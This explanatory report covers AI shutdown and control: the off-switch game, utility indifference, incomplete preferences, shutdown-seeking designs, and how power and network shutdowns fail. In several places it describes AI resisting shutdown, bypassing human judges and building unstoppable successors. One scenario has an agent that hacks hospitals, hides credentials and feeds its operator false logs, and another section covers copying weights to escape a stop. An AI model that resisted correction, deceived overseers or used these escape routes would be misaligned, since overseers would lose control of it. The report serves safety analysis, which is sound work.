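The gate with time limits proves something about the score, and the score can rise while the system gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct an example that needs no deception or self-reference. Here it is with ten tasks and a gate that counts only those solved within the time limit. In each round, the new version learns to solve one task quickly and loses the ability to solve another:

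| Round | Solved within the limit | Solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts all five changes, and the system can then solve half as many tasks as before. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast the two scores could diverge if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

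Chance can also raise a score. Suppose 1,000 candidates would each answer 70 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and a laboratory tests them on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best will score almost 75 per cent by luck. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concludes that a gain on test data is enough only if the range of changes the system can reach stays limited relative to the amount of data. A laboratory that lets its agents invent new kinds of change therefore needs more test data, even if the number of accepted changes stays the same.

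A proof about a score is a proof about safety only if every change that passes the check leaves the system at least as safe as before. A laboratory can make this more plausible by adding safety tests and rejecting any change that worsens the result of one of them. With 500 such tests, it can prove that no accepted change worsened any of those 500 results. But if the new system behaves dangerously in one situation out of 10,000, 500 randomly chosen tests have a 95 per cent chance of missing it. Whether the tests represent the situations that matter is an empirical question that no proof about the check can settle.

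### Keeping capability below a ceiling

A gate judges changes one at a time. A barrier certificate, a tool from control theory, is instead a proof that a system following certain rules can never leave a permitted region. To keep capability I below a ceiling M, an operator could enforce

dI/dt ≤ c·(M − I),

so that the permitted speed shrinks to zero as capability approaches the ceiling. If M is 10 and c is 0.05 a day, capability may rise by at most 0.25 a day when it stands at 5 and by 0.05 a day when it stands at 9. If it starts below 10 and the inequality always holds, it never passes 10.

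Jafari and colleagues claim they have built certificates of this kind for AI development. Their operator reads power use, temperature, data traffic and benchmark results at regular intervals, then adjusts power caps, job limits, training settings and an evaluation gate. They omit the design of the certificates and the proofs that the certificates tolerate errors "for brevity", so the inequality above is a textbook form rather than theirs.

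Any such certificate needs a reliable upper bound on how fast capability can rise under each setting of the controls. If a discovery doubles capability between two readings, the system can cross the ceiling before anyone adjusts the controls. The certificate also needs an accurate estimate of current capability, with a margin for errors and delay. For example, if the tests may read 10 per cent too low, their results arrive nine days late, and capability can rise by at most 0.05 a day, the operator must halt all growth when the reading reaches about 8.6 to stay below a ceiling of 10.

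Jafari and colleagues assume that measurement errors average out to zero. That assumption fails once a system reaches the top score on a test, because every later score is too low. Averaging more results from the same test would only make the operator more confident in a score that is too low.

Their framework also certifies that capability won't blow up, using a statistical test of whether the exponent p is above 1. If the test finds no convincing evidence of that, and the other conditions hold, they treat blow-up as ruled out. But with weak data, the test can fail to find convincing evidence even when p is above 1. Suppose p is 1.1, which led to blow-up after about four years in the earlier example, and each measurement of the growth rate has an error of about 20 per cent. Their sample-size formula implies that the operator would need roughly 620 independent measurements, all within one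 doubling of capability, to detect that p is above 1 four times out of five. With 20 measurements, the test would miss it almost nine times out of ten, and each miss would count in favour of the certificate.

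## Whether a system would accept being switched off

If a cap or a gate fails, the operator still has to stop the system. With most software, success depends only on the operator. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them. A system that understands its situation and can act outside a game might interfere with the shutdown. Whether it would do so depends on its preferences, meaning which options it would choose, whether or not it has feelings.

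### The argument from goals

A machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized this argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2008, Stephen Omohundro made the same point about goals in general. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described self-preservation as one of several "convergent" aims, which help with a wide range of final goals.

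Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Systems with those goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects mainly to the move from step 1 to step 2, because a system can have several goals at once. He writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A system that gives enough weight to human wishes would likewise lose something by resisting shutdown. The argument therefore needs a further premise about which goals systems will have and how they will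 weigh them.

He also objects that step 3 is too weak to support claims about existential risk, which require systems that would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would frustrate most goals that involve people.

One reply is that training may not produce the goals its designers intended. Developers often reward something they can measure instead of what they want. In one experiment, a simulated agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such failures come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question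 may not match what it would do with a real goal and the means to pursue it.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a more formal argument in 2023. Suppose a system faces a situation unlike any in its training, and shutting down is the best choice according to the rewards it has learned. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the system can keep returning to, a sufficiently patient system will do better by staying on. If both sets of rewards fit the training data equally well and are equally likely, resistance is at least as likely as acceptance, and more likely if there are several such states. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two sets are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either, even if it never saw one in training. This is a good reason to doubt the assumption, but it doesn't show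 how reliably a system would generalise about shutdown.

According to Thorstad's review, some models have resisted shutdown in some tests, and clearer instructions reduced or removed the effect.

His objections work best against people who claim that systems will resist. An operator who wants a guarantee must show that the system will comply, and the lack of a good argument for resistance does not prove that. Resistance can also matter without being catastrophic, since a system that delayed a stop by a few days could make a nine-day response too slow.

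### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a system has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In its model, a system tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

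Suppose the system estimates that the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person is a perfect judge, they will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Deferring to them is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the system should defer.

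Now suppose the system is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10 and otherwise expects it to be worth −20, and the judge makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Deferring is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4, so the system should bypass the judge.

| System's confidence that the action is good | Judge's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
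|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.4 |

With a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the system has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad. With a judge who errs 5 per cent of the time, the advantage disappears once the system's confidence passes about 97.4 per cent. For deferring to be worthwhile, the judge must err less than 2 per cent of the time when the system is 99 per cent confident, and less than about 0.2 per cent of the time when it is 99.9 per cent confident.

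Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a system whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²s − |μ|c.

Here c is the probability that the person overrules the system's best guess, and s measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. If the switch is triggered at random, s is zero and deferring can only do harm. The system has a reason to defer only if the person's decision carries information about the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the system's choice depends on five statistics.

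A system that learns fast may lose its reason to defer, because each successor in a development loop may have less doubt about what people want, while human judges make mistakes as often as before. Sometimes bypassing the judge would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the system relies on its own confidence when deciding whether to defer, and if that confidence is misplaced, it will dismiss the judge's objections in exactly the cases where the operator needs the switch.

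Designers could make the system less confident than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the system had more actions to choose from, as a highly capable system usually does.

The model also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if other sources exist, the system might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

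*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, that raises a related objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Once a system has learned everything it can from people, their decisions give it no new information. Suppose it is only 70 per cent sure that the action is good, so acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. If the person's decision can't reduce its doubt, waiting for permission is worth at most 1, and less if the person might refuse. The system's uncertainty is therefore a safeguard only if the person can resolve it.

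*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described how a system could be uncertain about the best way to pursue its goal and still resist correction, because it has no doubt about the goal itself. Suppose developers build a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, without specifying what produces it, and expect to correct any mistake by saying they are unhappy. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

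### Learning from interruptions without avoiding them

A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards which actions to take, and repeated interruptions can distort what it learns. For example, workers might stop a warehouse robot whenever it approaches the loading bay. If the robot treats the stops as a normal result of going there, it may learn to avoid the bay, or to approach it when nobody is watching.

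Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with "safely interruptible agents". As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result, an interruption temporarily forces the agent to behave differently. With some limits on how often interruptions occur, certain "off-policy" learning methods still find the best behaviour for the agent's rewards, as if nobody had interfered. Off-policy methods can learn about one way of behaving while following another.

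The result requires restrictions on the learning method and on how often people interrupt. It also covers only how interruptions affect learning. It doesn't show that a system that already understands its switch, and can plan around it, would leave the switch alone.

### Making the system indifferent

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, including attempts to shut it down. One approach is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, and the operator will press the button with probability 0.5. For a cost of 1, charged only if it keeps running, the system can either lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9:

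| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to a system. If the reward for being shut down is 0, the system resists shutdown. If the reward is 20, it tries to bring shutdown about, and it might do harm to make people press the button. Only a reward of 10 gives it no reason to interfere. But the reward has to change whenever the value of normal operation does. If that value rises to 30, a reward of 10 is too small.

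Utility indifference solves this by adjusting the reward continuously. For each action the system considers, designers add a correction to the value of shutting down:

correction = expected value if nobody presses − expected uncorrected value if somebody presses.

The two cases then always have the same expected value. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button, and won't accept even the smallest loss in normal operation to change the probability of a press. Until it sees a press, it behaves exactly like an ordinary system that believes nobody will ever press the button.

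That belief leads to strange choices. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. Now suppose it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The correction then gives the system 10 when the arm presses the button as well. The system therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news" and suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix it.

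### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proves that if a system meets six conditions and prefers the outcome in which its shutdown button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent a press whenever it can do so without giving anything up. If it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed, it will try to cause a press. The conditions include thinking at least one step ahead, having consistent preferences, and not caring about tampering with the button for its own sake.

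A useful system will usually have a preference about whether it is switched off. Thornley imagines a system that discovers between zero and five facts in a run, which can be short or long. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more discoveries. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long run gives 36 pairs. If the system can compare every pair and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run, so it may have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

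Patience gives a system more reason to resist being switched off. A useful system should be willing to give up 50 discoveries now for 101 in the next period. But if an early shutdown would limit it to the first 50, the same patience gives it a reason to forgo those and spend the resources on staying switched on for another period.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the system to stop. He compares the system to his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down gives the system evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and a system that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. However, the off-switch game shows that this evidence counts for less as the system becomes more confident. Thornley had already argued that nobody can yet confirm that a trained aversion to tampering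 would cover new situations or outweigh an unusually large gain.

His own proposal is to train systems whose preferences are incomplete. A system has a gap between two options if it doesn't prefer either one and isn't indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between a short run and a long run, one extra discovery in the long run would make it prefer the long run. If it has a gap between them, it may still have no preference after the extra discovery is added. The fact-finding system could then prefer more discoveries among runs of equal length but have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs.

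Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 by training agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button delayed shutdown. They scored an agent as "neutral" if it made each available length of run equally likely. They measured its usefulness by comparing the coins it collected in each run with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

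Thorstad argues that the second measure, usefulness, hides a large loss of performance. Suppose a short run offers at most one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that always extends its run collects 100 coins. A neutral agent extends half its runs and averages 50.5 coins, yet both agents get a perfect score for usefulness. If the long run offered a million coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. Thorstad calls losses like this a "safety tax" and says that developers should find out how serious a problem resistance is before they accept such losses. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

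The criticism is fair for tasks where a system can do much more good by running longer. An operator could recover some of the lost benefit by deciding when a run should continue, but would have to supervise the system more closely. The result also gives less protection than an operator might expect, because a neutral agent in these grid worlds still delays shutdown about half the time, even though it has no reason to favour a longer run.

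### Giving the system a goal of shutting down

Another approach is to make shutdown the system's goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. Such a system shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving a system the main goal of being shut down, but putting that goal out of reach at ordinary levels of ability, so that the system works on a secondary task instead. Its designers place it in a weak enclosure inside a much stronger one, with an off button between the two. Any dangerous ability should also let the system escape the inner enclosure and press the button. For example, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the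 system down after a single visit. If the system gained unrestricted access to the web, it would visit the page and be shut down.

This helps with accelerating growth because nobody needs to detect the new ability or decide what to do about it. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) calls the same behaviour a "tripwire". But the designers must anticipate every dangerous ability and make pressing the off button easier than causing harm. Conitzer warns that the system might delay shutdown to finish its secondary task, or create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. After a shutdown, the operator might strengthen the inner enclosure and restart the system, which would defeat the purpose.

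Soares and colleagues' worry about excessive rewards for shutdown applies here too, because a system that can't reach the button might threaten people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. Even if the design works, the operator can lose a useful system that would have done no harm.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a setting like the off-switch game, in which a system tries to satisfy a person's preferences. The person's message combines preferences about tasks with an instruction about shutdown, and neither may depend on the other. A non-Archimedean utility ranks one aim so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. If obeying the switch had that rank, no reward from the task could outweigh it. However, Soares and colleagues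 warn that a system meant to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Whether successors inherit the property

A system that accepts shutdown might still build one that doesn't. Soares and colleagues therefore require a corrigible system to preserve people's ability to shut it down when it modifies itself, and to create new agents only if they are corrigible too. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise says that a system should want to keep its off switch even when it could rewrite itself.

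Utility indifference adjusts a system's reward so that the shutdown case is worth as much to it as normal operation, but this doesn't ensure that the system will build successors that can be switched off. Suppose it can write its successor in two ways. One version is worth 100 in normal operation and stops on command. The other is worth 100.01 in normal operation but ignores the command, which is worth −1,000 before the correction. The correction adds 1,100.01 to the second version's value in the shutdown case, raising it to 100.01. The system therefore chooses the successor that can't be stopped, for a gain of 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the penalty. Armstrong's original version of the method avoids this failure, but a system that uses it acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

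They consider this harder to fix than the problem with the coin, because the correction that removes the system's reason to resist also removes its reason to preserve the switch. It is also unclear how much ordinary performance a system should give up to keep its successors easy to stop.

More recent work often leaves inheritance aside. Thornley notes that his definition of the shutdown problem, unlike corrigibility, doesn't require a system's acceptance of shutdown to survive when it modifies itself or creates new agents. Thorstad also excludes this requirement from his discussion. Even a complete solution to the problem as they define it would therefore cover only the current system, and not necessarily the modified versions or new agents that a development loop produces.

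Today, developers choose how to train each new generation, so they can train it to accept shutdown and test it before release. But agents now write some of the training code, and a short development cycle leaves less time for tests. Suppose each generation has an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's acceptance of shutdown, and nobody restores that acceptance once it is lost. The chance that it lasts a year is about 98 per cent with a new generation every six months, but about 54 per cent with one every six days. The operator would have to verify that each new generation accepts shutdown, or rely on a switch that works without the system's cooperation.

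## Where a shutdown can be applied and how it fails

An operator can stop a system without its cooperation by taking away something it needs, such as a login, the model it runs on, a network connection or electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the options as a ladder, with the electricity grid last because cutting it is the least precise and most costly step. The third column below follows from what each switch controls and isn't part of the paper's ladder.

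| Step | Who acts | What else stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Nothing | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Revoke credentials or disconnect voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | Other work under the same accounts | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Every other customer's use of it | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
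| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | Every other tenant's work | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, the building's owner | All other traffic on those lines | One connection stays open |
| 6. Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Anything on the same supply without a backup | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

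### Accounts, models and networks

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program use a service. Revoking one can stop a single agent without shutting down anything else. But each service controls only the credentials it issued, so cutting off all access for an agent with logins at 200 organisations would require each organisation to revoke its own. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

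Many agents are small programs that send requests to a model running on the machines of the model's developer. Such a program can move to another computer in seconds, but it stops working everywhere once the developer refuses its requests. The developer can refuse one customer or withdraw the model from all of them. Neither works if the agent can switch to another company's model or to a copy of the same model that someone is running on private hardware.

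The right switch also depends on the incident. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, a developer could stop a malicious customer by blocking an internet address or restricting access to the model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, they expect that stopping it may require several broader switches and more coordination between the switches' owners.

Cutting the network isolates a system without stopping it. The machines keep computing, which preserves evidence for investigators but lets the system continue any work that needs no outside connection. A large data centre may have lines from several carriers, and isolation works only if all of them cut their lines.

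### When a power cut would be wanted

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable machines and whose software nobody is able or willing to stop. They don't base their case on a threat to civilisation, because officials facing one might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond.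 The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

The first three steps of the ladder have now failed. Colgan and colleagues give four general reasons why this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree in time that the system is out of control. They warn against treating these as independent, since a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

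Even in this example, though, the data centre's owner could still unplug the firm's machines. If private companies won't act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order, and they call the grid "at best a weak backstop". (Who may issue such an order is a separate legal question.)

To shut down a system, officials must first find the machines running it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Eight H100 chips, enough for 80 agents in the earlier example, fit in one server that draws roughly 10 kilowatts. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a set of slides on a 2024 grid disturbance, lists 2 megawatts as the smallest data-centre load affected, which is 200 times what the server draws. A utility could not pick out such a server from its electricity readings.

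Investigators would also have to work out whose system it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, although it had the agents' records.

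### How data centres keep running without the grid

When grid voltage drops, a data centre's batteries take over at once, but they are meant to last only until a backup generator starts. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Public records describe three such events in northern Virginia, each of which began with a fault on a high-voltage line.

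On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device on a power line failed. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had controls that count such dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports that the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. About 1,260 of those megawatts dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. DCNN Magazine, summarising an equipment supplier's study, reports that no data-centre customer had an outage.

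Data centres dropped off the grid again on 17 February 2025. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number at roughly 40, compared with about 70 in 2024. PJM, the regional grid operator, put the lost demand at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event came at 7:56 on 22 July 2026, when a cable pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that 2,970 megawatts of demand disappeared within half a minute. This raised the voltage for everyone else, and 67 seconds later another 1,099 megawatts switched to backup. The preliminary total is about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the two waves combined. The data centres reconnected within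 30 minutes.

None of these events tested a deliberate power cut. NERC found that in 2024 the data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected them. Still, the same batteries and generators would respond if a utility cut the supply on purpose, and they can power a site for much longer than half an hour. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites Virginia's environment department on a substation fire in summer 2025 that left data centres on backup power for several days.

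American energy policy now relies on data centres' ability to run on their own power. During heat waves, the Energy Department has let grid operators direct large users to switch to their own generators, and the operators have included data centres among those users, according to Spotlight PA (2026). An order to leave the grid is therefore already routine, and a data centre can follow it without switching off any chips.

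Some sites hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to generate most of their power on site. An account in the AI Incident Database describes as many as 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI trains its models. Cutting off the gas might not shut down such a site either. When a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators.

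Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that rapid swings in AI power use are wearing out backup batteries and generators far sooner than expected. So neither an official who orders a power cut nor the data centre's owner can be sure whether the backup will work.

If the backup generators last three days, cutting utility power stops the site three days later. In the 200-day example, where capability becomes infinite on day 200, suppose the utility disconnects the site on day 195. Capability is 40 at that point and reaches 100 by day 198, when the fuel runs out.

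Shutting the machines down faster requires action inside the building. If staff keep the generators from starting before the power is cut, the machines will run only until the batteries are empty. But this requires the data-centre operator's help or physical access to its equipment. Officials would probably have turned to the utility because the operator refused or could not be reached, so the last step of the ladder is weakest when it is needed.

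### What a physical stop requires

Four conditions would guarantee that no copy of a system is running after a given deadline:

1. Responders have located every running copy.
2. They can cut off each one, including its backup power.
3. They finish before anyone, including the system itself, sets up a copy elsewhere.
4. Nobody restarts it.

The third condition depends on whether the shutdown comes before the model has been copied elsewhere, and the operator can slow the copying. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the same copy takes 22 hours, and at 1 megabit a second it takes three months. The limit helps only if it covers every route out of the building and was in place before the copying began. It also does little against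 programs that use a model running somewhere else, because they are small enough to copy quickly.

**A training run in one building** is the easiest case. The operator knows where the run is, and because its chips depend on one another's results, cutting off a large part of them halts the rest. If staff can disable the generators, the first two conditions hold. The third holds if no saved version of the model has left the site. Laboratories regularly save versions to resume from after a fault, so the fourth condition depends on who controls those files. Stopping the run does not undo what its agents have already done outside the building.

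**A model served from many sites.** The developer would normally stop the model through its own software, and a physical stop matters only if that fails. Suppose the model runs in 20 data centres belonging to several companies, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being off within an hour. The chance that all 20 are off by then is about 36 per cent. The sites must also be shut down at nearly the same time, because large services redirect requests from a failed site to those still running. Management software may restart stopped programs automatically, so the fourth condition can fail without anyone deciding to restart the system. Responders may also miss a copy, as OpenAI's did in July.

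**Weights already copied elsewhere.** Anyone with a model's weights (its parameters) and enough hardware can run the model. If a copy is already running on someone else's machines, the third condition failed before anyone ordered a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis. They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, and they say some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that an agent might copy itself while officials were still obtaining and carrying out a court order. Shutting down the largest sites would still cap the compute available to the remaining copies.

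### Last resorts against a system that has spread

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone after a physical stop has failed. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government.

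One way to shut down a runaway AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that, at its strongest, could induce 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor below, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. A strong pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

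Nobody could know how well this would work without doing it. It would wreck power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer considers it probably unworkable. He suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres would be better if the targets are known.

The second response is to shut down the internet. The government could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but many of them are abroad. It could instead target the domain name system, which translates names such as website addresses into numbers. Twelve organisations run the system's central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.

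Physically disconnecting the whole internet is not feasible, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would still work. The outage would also harm finance, public safety and industrial control. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet.

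The third response is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would multiply across computers and use up the processing power it needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would look for copies of the AI and delete them. This could be more precise than the other two responses, but such tools are speculative and could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

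### The switch as a hazard

A shutdown triggered by a false alarm can do harm. A few people lose some work if it revokes one agent's login, but every customer loses the service at once if it withdraws a widely used model.

In the Virginia events, many protective devices reacted to the same minor fault by switching data centres to backup power. Power Magazine calls the switch a success inside each building, but the grid lost thousands of megawatts of demand without warning. A sudden drop in demand raises frequency and voltage, which can damage equipment and cause power stations to disconnect. PJM thinks the data centres' controls are too sensitive, since the grid had already isolated the broken line correctly.

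An emergency order to disconnect many data centres at once would have the same effect. A March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, reproduced in Christie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, quotes a senior PJM manager worrying about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. Four months later the grid lost about 3,800 megawatts, and its operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. This suggests operators could manage a planned cut of similar size, particularly with advance notice, but it is weak evidence about a larger one. The data centres would also need to be reconnected carefully, because NERC warns that too much demand returning at once can strain the grid again.

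Someone who stole the credentials for a central shutdown system could disable a model for all its customers with one command, or threaten to. A system that could switch many data centres on and off would be even more dangerous. *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a warning that hijacked cloud accounts alone might be enough to bring down a grid. Requiring two people to approve every shutdown makes theft and mistakes less likely, but it slows the response, and the shutdown fails if either person is unreachable. Colgan and colleagues also raise the possibility that the AI system could interfere with the computers that carry the order.

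The people a shutdown is meant to protect may depend on the system. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming emergency cases, and an agent built on the same model starts attacking hospitals. Withdrawing the model stops the agent, but it also takes away the emergency department's usual tool when the department is most likely to be under pressure. A utility that uses the model to forecast demand would have a similar problem, and the shutdown itself could cause a sudden change in demand. Revoking only the agent's access would avoid both problems, if responders knew which access to revoke.

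Customers can prepare for a shutdown by keeping a manual procedure or a second supplier's model ready. A hospital, for example, would need to practise with its fallback regularly and check that the second model doesn't run in the same data centre as the first.

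## How reliable emergency stops are

Engineers at a chemical plant assume that its emergency shutdown will sometimes fail, and they estimate how often. They measure this as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety device does not act when it is needed. A device with a probability of 0.01 fails once in 100 demands on average. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the systems that automatically halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Engineers who build those systems have to state a failure rate and support it with evidence, and an AI laboratory could do the same for its kill switch.

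### Targets and proof tests

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that faces a demand no more than once a year, they are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Worst rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
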